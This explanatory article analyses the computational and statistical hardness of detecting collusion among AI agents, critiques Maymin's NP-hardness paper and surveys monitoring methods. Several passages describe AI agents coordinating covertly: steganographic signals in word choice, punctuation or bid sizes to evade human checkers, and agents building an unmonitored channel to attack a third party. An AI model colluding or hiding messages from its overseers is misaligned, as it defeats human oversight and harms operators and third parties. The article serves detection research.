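# The computational hardness of detecting collusion among many AI agents

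## What does it mean for collusion among AI agents to be hard to detect?

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that serves the group's aims and either harms others or breaks the operator's rules. The agents are programs, many of them now built on large language models, that set prices, bid in auctions, vote on committees or review one another's work with little human supervision. A monitor is a person or another program that decides from observed data whether the agents are colluding. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion among people. AI agents make the subject worth revisiting because there can be far more of them, because they can exchange messages that no human reader would find suspicious, and because part of the problem can now be stated mathematically, in terms of how much data and computation a monitor would need.

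Suppose twenty AI agents bid for advertising slots on a website, each for a different company. The highest bidder wins the slot and pays the second-highest bid. One slot is worth $10, $9 and $8 to three of the companies, and at most $6 to any of the others, one of which values it at exactly $6. If every agent bids what the slot is worth to its company, the winner pays $9. But the agents for the top three companies have settled into taking turns winning. Two of them bid $5, the third wins and pays $6, and the website's owner receives $3 less. A monitor sees the twenty bids and any messages the agents sent.

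Three obstacles can defeat this monitor. First, the data may hold too little information. A $5 bid from a colluder looks exactly like a $5 bid from an honest agent whose company values the slot at $5, and the monitor never sees the valuations. Second, the search may take too much computation, because the monitor doesn't know which agents to suspect, and twenty agents can form more than a million different groups. Third, there may be no agreed line between collusion and legitimate behaviour. If the three agents never communicated, and each simply learned from past auctions that bidding against the other two raises the price, their behaviour would count as collusion under some rules but not others. More data helps with the first obstacle and better algorithms with the second, but neither settles which rule to apply, so it makes sense to start there.

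### Explicit, tacit and secret collusion

Collusion is usually divided into explicit collusion, in which agents discuss their plan in messages, and tacit collusion, in which they send no messages and make no agreement. In tacit collusion, each agent reacts to what the others do, and these reactions keep the arrangement going. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, give the example of an online marketplace where every seller's agent learns that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level. A monitor that reads the sellers' messages finds no evidence of a plan because the agents never discussed one, and Reid and colleagues call such collusion "hard to establish after the fact".

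Collusion is secret when agents conceal it from whoever oversees them, even if they communicate a lot with each other. They may use a private channel or steganography, which hides one message inside another that looks innocent. Reid and colleagues note that agents can hide the message in their choice of words or topic, or in actions such as the size and timing of bids. In the advertising auction, a bid of $5.03 rather than $5.07 could signal whose turn comes next.

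Agents can collude covertly without wanting to deceive anybody. *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes two agents that assess a job candidate, one from the application and the other from the interview transcript. They are instructed to predict suitability accurately and to leave out sensitive attributes such as gender, and a human checks the text for any mention of them. If biased training data make gender useful for the prediction, the best-scoring strategy is to pass it along in a form the human will miss, such as the placement of punctuation. The two agents have no conflict of interest with each other and no rival to cheat. The concealment results from ordinary optimisation towards a badly specified goal.

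Existing definitions of collusion are hard to apply to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that collusion has no universal definition, that intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm, and that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for agents whose communication looks nothing like human communication. It also notes that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, without any exchange between them. For example, if twenty bidders run copies of the same model, their bids may be strongly correlated even if they never communicate.

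Monitors also differ in what they can observe. Motwani and colleagues distinguish black-box monitors, which only read the channels between agents, from white-box monitors, which can also inspect each agent's internal state and rerun the agent on chosen inputs. Either kind can be passive or can intervene by injecting its own messages. A claim that collusion is undetectable means little unless we know which of these monitors it concerns.

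### Two formal definitions

A detector needs something to be right or wrong about, and two formal definitions give quite different answers.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by which agents gain and which lose. It models the agents as players in a repeated game in which each player sees only part of the situation and receives a numerical payoff, its utility. Let π and π′ be two ways the whole population could behave, and let Uⁱ(π) be the utility that player i expects under π. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for a set of at least two colluders against a set of at least one victim, if every colluder has Uⁱ(π′) > Uⁱ(π) and every victim has Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π). It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no single player could gain by changing only its own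 behaviour. The definition does not require secrecy or intent, on the ground that the harm is the same without them.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on utilities, because nobody knows whether a language model has coherent utilities and the operator does not much care. They cite a recent security incident in which agents confined to closed test environments built an unmonitored communication channel and used it to coordinate attacks on a third party, the company Hugging Face. The attacks harmed the company, but no agent ended up worse off, and it is not obvious that any ended up better off.

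Rose and colleagues' own definition has two conditions. A group G of two or more agents colludes at time t if all its members have communicated by then, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and if every member takes an action that the operator has classed as harmful. An earlier version had a third condition, causality, which required that the agent would not have acted as it did without the communication. They dropped it for practical purposes, because testing it means rerunning events with the message removed, which a monitor often cannot do.

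The definitions disagree on several cases from the advertising auction. Suppose three agents independently get better at forecasting what a slot is worth, so they win more and their rivals win less. This change is weakly collusive under the utility definition, though most people would call it competition. For Rose and colleagues, it is not collusion unless the operator has some reason to class better forecasting as harmful. Now suppose three agents agree to hold back their bids, but an outsider outbids them every time. They gain nothing, so this is not collusion under the utility definition. It is collusion under the communication definition, provided holding back is on the operator's list. Under the utility definition, victims must also be players in the game, so an analyst who models only the twenty bidders would leave out the main victim in this example, the website's owner.

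The communication definition is convenient but has two weaknesses. If all past bids are public, every agent has observed every other, so the whole population automatically meets the communication condition. The definition then covers any two or more agents that did something on the harmful list, even if they misbehaved for unrelated reasons. A $5 bid also doesn't look harmful by itself, so to put it on the list, the operator must already know that the slot was worth $9 to the bidder.

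The same monitor, raising the same alarms on the same data, can have different error rates under different definitions of collusion, because the definition determines which episodes count. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) counts only secret coordination that departs from the system designer's rules, which excludes open collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura et al., 2026), a framework for auditing teams of language-model agents, finds that evidence from what agents do can differ from evidence in what they write, and it separates direct, hidden and attempted collusion accordingly. Detection rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without first comparing their definitions.

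### Detection as a hypothesis test

Once collusion is defined, detecting it means choosing between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis H₀, no group of agents colludes, and under the alternative H₁, at least one group does. The monitor computes a number from the data it receives and raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold. It can raise a false alarm when no group is colluding (a type-I error, with probability α) or miss collusion that is present (a type-II error, with probability β). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

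The trade-off between missed collusion and false alarms matters most when collusion is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of collusive auctions and raises a false alarm in only 1% of honest ones, and one auction in a thousand is collusive. Out of 100,000 auctions, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

If H₁ were a single, fully specified alternative, such as "agents 3, 7 and 12 are taking turns in exactly this way", the best test would be known. The monitor would divide the probability of the data under collusion by their probability under honesty and raise an alarm when the ratio is large. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses collusion less often. But H₁ here is a set of alternatives, with at least one for every possible group. The monitor can take the largest ratio over all groups or average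 the ratios. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every alternative and think there probably isn't one, because the best test depends on how the agents collude, which the monitor may not know. If agents collude rarely but blatantly, the monitor should look at the single most suspicious moment, whereas if they collude constantly but faintly, it should add up the evidence over time.

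Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to make a decision with a given reliability. Suppose two independent agents would move their bids in the same direction in 50% of rounds, and a colluding pair would do so in 55%. A monitor needs about 1,100 rounds to keep its false-alarm and miss rates to 5% each. If the colluding pair moves together in only 51% of rounds, the monitor needs about 27,000, because the requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap between the colluding and independent rates. Patient colluders can therefore make detection much harder by accepting a little less profit.

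Identifying the coalition, the subgroup that colludes, requires more than showing that collusion occurred somewhere. A fall in the website's revenue across thousands of slots might be convincing evidence that something is wrong without revealing which three of the twenty agents are responsible. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu et al., 2026) lists this attribution problem among the open challenges. Some studies avoid it by assuming that the coalition's members are known. The audits in *Colosseum*, for example, measure how badly a given group behaves but do not identify the group.

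Proving collusion to a third party, such as a court or the company whose agent is accused, is even harder, and a score good enough to justify a closer look can fall well short of proof. The third party did not watch the auction and may not trust the monitor. It will want innocent explanations ruled out, including the common cause that Hammond and colleagues describe. It will probably also ask whether the agents would have bid differently if they had not been in contact. This is the causality condition, which Rose and colleagues dropped because it is so hard to test.

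### Counting the coalitions

How many groups might the monitor have to consider? Each of n agents is either in the group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. One of these is the empty group and n of them contain a single agent, who cannot collude alone. That leaves

2ⁿ − n − 1

possible coalitions. Four agents can form 11 of them: six pairs, four trios and the whole set. Twenty agents can form 1,048,555, which a computer checking a billion groups a second gets through in about a millisecond. A hundred agents can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the same computer would need some 40 trillion years.

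As the number of possible groups grows, the computation needed to check them all increases much faster than the data needed. Testing more groups creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the monitor needs stronger evidence against each one. Assume that an honest group's score follows a bell curve and that the monitor wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm. With one suspect group, the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above the average. It rises to 5.6 when testing every possible group among twenty agents, and to about 11.9 for a hundred agents. A steady signal grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so testing all 10³⁰ groups instead of one requires roughly 26 times as many rounds for an even chance of catching the coalition. Checking the groups one by one requires 10³⁰ times as much computation. The monitor can therefore have enough data to detect a coalition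 even when an exhaustive search is infeasible.

A large search space does not by itself make a problem hard, because other methods may be faster than exhaustive search. A hundred bids have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, but a laptop can sort them almost instantly because each comparison between two bids rules out a huge number of orders at once.

Sorting even solves one version of the collusion problem outright. Rose and colleagues consider a monitor that has a suspicion score for each agent. They assume that the scores are independent and bell-shaped, and that collusion raises every member's average by the same amount. Under those assumptions the most likely coalition of size k consists of the k agents with the highest scores. The reason is simple: swapping a member for a higher-scoring outsider always makes the group look more suspicious, so no group can beat the top k. Ten agents out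 of a hundred can form 17 trillion groups, and the monitor finds the best one by sorting a hundred numbers. (Rose and colleagues concede that real scores will generally not be independent.)

A similar simplification holds in auction design. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) studies auctions in which a miner, the party that assembles transactions on a blockchain, selects among the bidders. If the auction's rules allow any profitable collusion with the miner, they allow one that involves just two bidders, so an analyst checking whether the rules are open to abuse can ignore larger groups. The result does not help an analyst decide from data whether anyone has colluded.

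The sorting shortcut works because each piece of evidence concerns a single agent. When the evidence lies only in relations between agents, such as which pairs move their bids together, there may be no individual score to sort by. Whether a cleverer method can still avoid the search depends on the structure of the problem, and complexity theory studies when this is possible.

### What "computationally hard" means

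Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, like n² or n³, and slow if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some fast algorithm solves. For example, sorting a list of bids shows whether any two agents submitted the same one. The class NP contains the problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to fill in but seconds to verify.

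The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) has an example much closer to collusion. Somebody at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that mathematicians call a clique. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300.

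A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Theorists prove this by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Suppose a monitor has a list of the pairs of agents whose bids move together, and must decide whether there is a group of 300 agents in which every pair is on the list. If we replace "are friends" with "move together", any Facebook network becomes an input for the monitor. A fast algorithm for the monitor's problem would therefore also quickly find cliques, which are groups whose members are all friends with one another. Through further translations, it would solve tens of thousands of other problems for which no one has found a fast algorithm. Translating the monitor's problem into the clique problem instead would show only that it is no harder than finding cliques. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive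 if and only if P != NP*, uses a reduction from a standard problem about logical formulas to argue that a version of collusion detection is NP-hard.

Whether NP-hard problems lack fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which is still open as of December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Theorists had regarded this result as a warm-up for the main question since the late 1970s, as *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains. Even a proof that P equals NP might not supply a method fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin point out.

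NP-hardness describes the worst case. No fast algorithm solves every input of an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP, but nearly all the inputs a monitor meets may still be easy. For example, suppose each pair among a thousand agents is linked with probability 1/2, and links are then added so that 500 colluders are all linked to one another. An honest agent has about 500 links and a colluder about 750, so counting links exposes the coalition, even though finding cliques is NP-hard in general. A problem is hard on average when fast algorithms fail on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Average-case hardness is usually more relevant to a monitor, but colluders do not act at random. Agents that know about the monitor may choose behaviour that is hard to detect, if they can find any that still serves their purpose.

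Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, since a cipher that was secure only for a few keys would be useless. It also supplies the strongest sense in which collusion could be computationally hidden. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. A long output from a good cipher with a 128-bit key and a long run of coin tosses are believed to be indistinguishable in this sense. An observer with unlimited time could try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys and see that one of them fits, but no real observer can. Motwani and colleagues describe forms of steganography with this type of security, where the messages contain evidence of the hidden payload but no feasible algorithm can detect it. They also describe perfectly secure steganography, in which messages with and without a hidden payload follow exactly the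 same distribution. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not help a monitor that sees only these messages, because they contain no information about whether a payload is present.

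## Has collusion detection been proved NP-hard?

One version of collusion detection has been proved NP-hard, but it concerns detection by the cartel's own members. In *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, Philip Maymin of Fairfield University considers firms that have agreed to keep prices high and want to know whether one of them is cheating on the agreement. He proves that a formal version of their question is NP-hard, and argues that cartels therefore collapse in complex markets. The proof does not cover the problem of an authority that wants to know whether a cartel exists at all.

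Hardness helps cartels survive if it prevents an authority from detecting them. But if it prevents a cartel's members from detecting cheating, each of them can undercut the others without being punished, and the cartel collapses. Maymin's result would therefore benefit customers if it held in real markets.

### The market and the detection problem

In Maymin's model, N firms each sell K products and set their prices each period. The quantities they sell depend on all the prices, random noise, and a demand state θ, which represents outside conditions such as the weather. No firm observes θ, but after each period all firms see every firm's prices and sales. The firms share an agreement σ, a rule that assigns a full set of prices σ(θ) to each demand state.

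The input to the Collusion Detection Problem is a description of the market, the agreement σ, and one period's prices p and quantities q. The problem is to decide whether some demand state θ satisfies p = σ(θ) and, together with some noise, explains the quantities. If such a state exists, the data are consistent with everyone having kept to the agreement. If not, Maymin concludes that some firm deviated.

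The difficulty comes from the number of demand states. If θ records n separate yes-or-no conditions, there are 2ⁿ states, although a short formula may describe how each state affects demand. A large search space does not by itself make a problem hard, so Maymin needs a reduction to prove NP-hardness.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

Maymin starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes every clause in the formula true. Each clause consists of three alternatives joined by "or". Maymin turns each variable into a condition that affects demand and each clause into a firm with one product. A firm sells a baseline quantity, plus one extra unit if those conditions make its clause true. All firms agree to charge the same price under all conditions.

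A small example has three conditions: whether it is a holiday, whether it is raining and whether fuel is cheap. The baseline is 10 units, and the noise is always less than half a unit. Three firms get their extra unit as follows:

- Firm A: if it is a holiday, or it is raining, or fuel is cheap.
- Firm B: if it is not a holiday, or it is not raining, or fuel is cheap.
- Firm C: if it is not a holiday, or it is raining, or fuel is not cheap.

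Suppose the firms sell 11.2, 10.9 and 11.3 units. All three must have received the extra unit, so the detector has to find a state that makes all three clauses true. A rainy working day with expensive fuel is one such state, because the rain satisfies A's clause and the working day satisfies B's and C's. The data are therefore consistent with the agreement.

Now suppose there are eight firms, one for each clause that can be written by taking each of these three conditions or its opposite. Each of the eight possible states makes exactly one clause false, so exactly one firm does not get its extra unit. If all eight firms appear to have sold about 11 units, no state fits those sales and the answer is no.

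The Collusion Detection Problem, as Maymin defines it, is NP-hard, because an algorithm that always solved it quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Three conditions give only eight states, which anybody can check by hand, but a hundred conditions give about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

### Public prices make cheating visible

However, this problem has little to do with detecting cheating. In the reduction, every firm charges the agreed price, and all the firms can see this. To check whether anyone has undercut the others, a firm only has to compare each price with the agreed one. With eight firms, that takes eight comparisons, and the firm doesn't need to consider the weather.

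The hard part of the problem is checking whether the quantities fit the model once all the prices have matched. In a market that works as described, they always do, because an actual demand state and actual noise produced them. In the example, eight firms can't all sell about 11 units, because one of them always sells about 10. Such figures would show that the sales data or the model was wrong, not that a firm had changed its price.

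So for any data this market can generate, the correct answer is yes if every price equals the agreed price and no otherwise. The problem is NP-hard only because its definition also allows data the market could never generate.

Firms in this market would have no reason to undercut one another anyway. Demand in the reduction does not depend on price, so a firm that charged less would sell the same quantity for less money. Maymin presents his work as a formal version of the economist George Stigler's 1964 observation that the main difficulty for a cartel is to detect "secret price-cutting". But the firms in Maymin's model can see one another's prices, so they do not have the problem that Stigler described.

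### The main theorem and its extra assumption

Maymin's main theorem builds on the folk theorem, a family of results about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Patient players can sustain cooperation in such games by threatening to punish anyone who deviates, as long as the others notice the deviation. According to Maymin's theorem, if P = NP, firms can check compliance quickly, and patient firms can sustain the prices that maximise their joint profit. If P ≠ NP and the market also satisfies a condition that Maymin calls Assumption 6, the firms can't check compliance, and prices fall to the competitive level. P ≠ NP alone is not enough for this second result, although the paper's title omits the extra condition.

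Assumption 6 is a claim about average-case hardness. It requires that no fast algorithm answers the Collusion Detection Problem correctly with probability noticeably above 1/2 when the demand state and the noise are random.

It is hard to see what data could satisfy this assumption. If all the firms keep to the agreement, the correct answer is always yes, because the real demand state and the real noise explain the data. An algorithm that always answers yes is then right every time. If firms deviate in 10% of periods, the same algorithm is still right at least 90% of the time. For blind guessing to do no better than a coin toss, the correct answer would have to be no in almost exactly half of all periods. But the assumption doesn't specify how often or in what way firms deviate, and they never deviate in the equilibrium that the theorem is meant to rule out.

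The assumption would still fail for the agreement in the theorem even with a half-and-half mixture. Maymin defines the collusive outcome as the single set of prices with the highest expected joint profit. If the firms agree on those prices, comparing prices is enough to decide every case. If the agreed prices instead vary with the demand state, the firms can't follow the agreement, because none of them observes the state.

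A lemma in the proof is meant to get around this. It states that every firm has a profitable deviation that no fast algorithm can recognise. The deviation must lie between the prices that the agreement would require of that firm in different states, so there is no room for one when the agreement sets only one price. The lemma also requires enough noise to disguise the deviation's effect on sales. But then the firms lack information, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help them. Collusion would fail even if P equalled NP, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

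Maymin defends Assumption 6 by arguing that markets where collusion is easy to detect are rare. He describes demand by a set of coefficients and argues that detection is easy only if the coefficients have some special structure, for example if demand for each product does not depend on the other products' prices. Coefficients chosen at random would almost never have such a structure. He compares his assumption to those of cryptographers, who also rely on problems that nobody has proved hard.

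But a cryptographer specifies how to generate the random instances, so that others can try to solve them. Maymin's reduction shows only that some inputs are hard if P ≠ NP, and it doesn't follow that a typical market produces them. More importantly, comparing prices reveals cheating whatever the demand coefficients are, so choosing the coefficients at random can't make cheating harder to detect.

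Maymin also makes two concessions that would weaken the theorem even if its proof were sound. First, a cartel doesn't need perfect detection. He argues that if a fast method classifies deviations correctly more than half the time, sufficiently patient firms can sustain a corresponding share of the collusive profit, so the NP-hardness of exact detection "does not protect competition if approximate detection suffices". He adds that AI systems already detect deviations with well over 50% accuracy in real markets, but offers no measurements. Second, firms can follow simple rules that require no difficult computation, such as matching the industry leader's price. He replies that such rules fail in sufficiently complex markets, but he doesn't prove it.

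Two broader conclusions of the paper depend on the same theorem. Maymin had argued in an earlier paper, *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010), that market prices can reflect all the information in past prices only if P equals NP. Combining the two papers, he concludes that no market can be both efficient and competitive. He also predicts that as AI gives firms more computing power, markets will move from competition to a period of intermittent price wars and then to stable collusion. AI agents may well make collusion more common, but a lack of computing power was not what prevented it if the members of a cartel can see one another's prices.

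There seems to be no published analysis of the proof in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted the paper's abstract, filed it under "Claims…" and added no commentary.

### The two-firm example, recomputed

The paper illustrates its argument with two firms that sell one product each. Firm i sells

qᵢ = a − pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ

units on average, where pⱼ is its rival's price. The number a is 10 when demand is high and 4 when it is low, with equal probability, and each unit costs 1 to make. The prices in the paper do not follow from this formula.

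A firm that knows a and takes its rival's price as given earns most by charging (a + 1 + 0.5pⱼ)/2. If both do this, each charges (a + 1)/1.5. If they instead choose a common price p to maximise their joint profit, each earns (p − 1)(a − 0.5p), which is highest at p = a + 0.5.

| | Printed in the paper | Solved from the demand formula |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price, high demand | 5 | 7.33 |
| Competitive price, low demand | 2.5 | 3.33 |
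| Joint-profit price, high demand | 7 | 10.50 |
| Joint-profit price, low demand | 4 | 4.50 |
| Average profit per firm, competing | 12.5 | 22.78 |
| Average profit per firm, colluding | 22.5 | 25.63 |

The printed collusive price for high demand, 7, is lower than the true competitive price. With the correct figures, collusion raises profits by 12.5%, not 80%.

Maymin then imagines that firm 2 charges 5.5 when the agreement calls for 7 or 4, and says that firm 1 can't be sure this is a deviation unless it knows the demand state. But 5.5 is wrong in both states, so firm 1 doesn't need to know which one holds. Firm 2 could instead charge its low-demand price while demand is high. That deviation would still be detectable, because firm 1 would be charging its high-demand price and the agreement never combines the two.

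The model assumes that neither firm can observe the demand state, so each has to set one price for both states. At the average value a = 7, the competitive price is 5.33 and the joint-profit price is 7.50. Each firm earns 18.78 on average when they compete and 21.13 when they collude. If one firm charges 7.50, the other earns the most by undercutting it at about 5.88, which yields 23.77.

Suppose each firm charges 7.50 until it sees any other price, and 5.33 for ever after. Let δ be the value that a firm places on a unit of profit next period, relative to one now. Cheating gains 23.77 − 21.13 = 2.64 once and then loses 21.13 − 18.78 = 2.35 in every later period. Keeping to the agreement pays if

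δ ≥ (23.77 − 21.13) / (23.77 − 18.78) ≈ 0.53.

A firm that values next period's profit at more than 53% of this period's will therefore collude. It only needs to check its partner's price to detect cheating, so the collusion is stable whether or not P equals NP.

The same strategy works with more firms if each earns more under the agreement than under competition. Maymin also proves that finding the most profitable agreement and finding the best punishment are both NP-hard, but a cartel doesn't need to do either. Its members can agree on any price that is good enough for all of them, and they can punish a cheat by going back to competitive prices, which Maymin shows are easy to compute for standard forms of demand.

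### The transparency paradox

Published prices usually help customers find the best offer and authorities spot suspicious patterns. Maymin argues that they also help cartels, because a member with more accurate data can rule out more of the innocent explanations for a rival's behaviour. He calls this the transparency paradox and warns that rules such as real-time price reporting might encourage the collusion they are meant to prevent.

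His proof assumes that a cartel member's search gets easier as fewer demand states fit the data. His own reduction is a counterexample. If we remove all the noise from it, fewer states may fit the data, but finding one still means solving the same 3-SAT formula.

The paradox doesn't depend on this proof, however, because a lack of information can undermine collusion regardless of computational hardness. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers players who see only noisy signals of what the others did. The signals are differentially private, meaning that no single player's action changes the signals' probabilities by much. In every equilibrium, the players then behave in each period approximately as they would if the game were played just once. Even with faster computers, a threat to punish deviations would have almost no effect, because a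 deviation barely changes what anyone sees.

The advertising auction from the previous section shows how the same data can help both sides. Suppose the website tells each bidder only whether it won and what it has to pay, and the colluder whose turn it is to win has to pay $7 instead of the usual $6. If it knows that no outsider would bid more than $6, it can infer that one of its two partners has broken the agreement, but not which one. It can only end the arrangement with both or do nothing. If the website published all the bids, the winner could identify the culprit and punish it alone.

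Maymin recommends that regulators make markets harder for cartels to monitor, for example by staggering price changes, obscuring information about demand or requiring firms to use different pricing algorithms. These measures could also make markets harder for the authority to monitor. To avoid this, the authority could require firms to report detailed data in confidence while the public receives delayed or less precise figures, just as the auction website's owner sees every bid but doesn't have to share them with the bidders. Customers could then no longer compare current prices as easily.

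### Can the firms find a collusive equilibrium?

Before a cartel can detect deviations, it needs strategies that no member wants to deviate from. Earlier researchers studied how hard these strategies are to compute. They had hoped it would be easy, because the folk theorem shows that repeated games have many Nash equilibria. It is easy for two players, and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) credits Littman and Stone with a fast algorithm for that case, published in the early 2000s.

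*The myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) showed that finding an equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is at least as hard as finding one for a two-player game played once, which computer scientists believe to be intractable in general. The proof converts any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria, even under repetition, correspond to those of the original game played once. The relevant complexity class is PPAD, not NP. PPAD contains problems for which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find.

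The obstacle is working out the punishment. Players deter deviation by threatening to hold a deviator to its minimax payoff, the most it can secure when everyone else works against it. If several punishers must randomise independently, even calculating this payoff is NP-hard.

This hardness result applies to every equilibrium of the repeated game, including the one in which the players repeat a one-shot equilibrium for ever. In the games that Borgs and colleagues construct, competitive behaviour is therefore as hard to compute as collusive behaviour. So the result does not show that computational limits protect markets from collusion, though, like Maymin's theorem, it might suggest this.

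Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute its significance. Borgs and colleagues assume that players remember nothing of their earlier computations and must be safe against opponents with unlimited computing power. Halpern and colleagues let players keep a limited memory and consider only deviations that a fast algorithm could carry out. Under these assumptions, if secure public-key encryption exists, a fast algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

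The strategy starts with all players repeating a fixed sequence of moves, chosen to give them the desired payoffs. If one player deviates, the others become punishers and use their next moves to send messages, with some moves standing for 0 and the rest for 1. Each punisher broadcasts a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that punisher can decrypt. One punisher then picks a random number, encrypts it and sends it to the others. They all use that number to generate the same stream of apparently random choices, which lets them coordinate a punishment that the deviator can't predict, even after seeing every move.

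This solves the problem of punishment because the punishers no longer randomise independently. Finding the best coordinated punishment is a linear programming problem, which fast algorithms can solve. In a second version of the strategy, Halpern and colleagues change the keys regularly and limit how long the punishment lasts, so that the punishers are willing to carry it out.

Public-key encryption can exist only if P differs from NP. Hard problems therefore help the players cooperate in this construction, whereas Maymin expects hard problems to make cooperation collapse. He cites Borgs and colleagues but not this reply. The punishers need no private channel, because they exchange their secret through ordinary moves in the game. As long as nobody deviates, they never use the encryption, so an outside monitor sees only a repeating sequence of moves.

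The method is less helpful to very large groups. Halpern and colleagues treat the number of players as fixed, and the length of the sequence of moves in their general construction can grow like nᶜ for c players with n possible moves each. For a hundred agents with two moves each, that would be about 10³⁰ moves. A cartel whose members charge the same price every day doesn't need such a sequence.

### What a worst-case result would mean for an authority

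None of these results covers detection by an outside authority. Maymin's firms know what they agreed and check the data against it, while an authority has to consider agreements it has never seen. If it allows for every conceivable agreement, it will always find one that fits, because the firms could have agreed on the very prices they charged. To distinguish a cartel from honest competition, the authority needs a model of how honest firms behave and some assumption that limits what cartels do.

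A proof that the authority's problem is NP-hard in such a model would be a worst-case result, so a fast algorithm could still work in nearly all the markets the authority deals with. Computational Complexity points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that do well on the problems people care about. SAT solvers, which solve logical formulas, are an example. An authority could translate a question about its data into a formula and run a SAT solver on it.

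Recent progress on 3-SAT shows how loosely theoretical and practical difficulty are connected. Until October 2026, many theorists assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n. OpenAI then disproved it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. That is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

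The improvement is also tiny at realistic sizes. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, the expression that multiplies n is about 0.97 for a million variables. The mathematician's breakthrough is therefore no use to a cartel or an authority. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new method will never beat the technique behind today's practical solvers.

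The recent proof of VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP, because it concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes P versus NP as still far out of reach. But Basu and Sabin quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would make little difference to detecting collusion, because Maymin's theorem already assumes P ≠ NP for its claim about competition and would still need Assumption 6.

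An authority would learn more from a hardness result that specifies how honest agents behave, how a coalition changes the data and how large the coalition is. The authority could then compare those conditions with the market it oversees. Research on hidden subgroups in random networks provides results of this kind.

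## How hard is it to find a colluding subgroup among many agents?

The difficulty depends mainly on whether colluders look unusual individually or only in relation to each other. If each colluder's own behaviour is slightly unusual, a monitor can find the most suspicious coalition among thousands of agents by sorting them by how unusual they are. If only the relations between colluders are unusual, no known fast method finds small coalitions as well as an exhaustive search does, and many researchers conjecture that none exists.

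Statisticians study the problem by planting a pattern in noise. *On Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2010) analyses a model in which the monitor receives a list of numbers. If nobody colludes, the numbers all follow the same bell curve, with average 0 and standard deviation 1. If there is a coalition, the numbers in some unknown set have a positive average μ instead. A number can describe a single agent, such as how suspicious its bids look, or a pair of agents, such as how closely their bids move together. The monitor's risk is its false-alarm probability plus its miss probability, averaged over all the sets that could be the real one. A monitor that ignores the data has a risk of 1.

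### When each colluder looks slightly unusual

Suppose the monitor has one suspicion score per agent, and each score is independent and has a bell-shaped distribution. The monitor can then find the most likely coalition of size k by sorting the scores. Rose and colleagues prove that this works even if the monitor knows only the standard deviation σ, and not the average honest score or how much collusion raises it. They use a generalised likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the best-fitting version of each hypothesis explains the data.

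For a candidate group G of k agents out of n, let D be the members' average score minus the outsiders' average. The best-fitting honest explanation gives everybody the same average. The best-fitting collusive explanation sets the members apart from the outsiders by exactly D. If D is positive, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two is

log Λ = k(n − k)D² / (2nσ²),

and otherwise it is zero. When k is fixed, only D varies from group to group. The total of all the scores is fixed too, so D is largest when the members' scores add up to the most, and that group is the top k.

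If the monitor doesn't know k, it can sort the agents once, compute the ratio for the top two, the top three and so on, and keep the group with the highest ratio. Picking the group with the largest D would be a mistake, because a very small group can easily have a large D by chance. The factor k(n − k) corrects for this.

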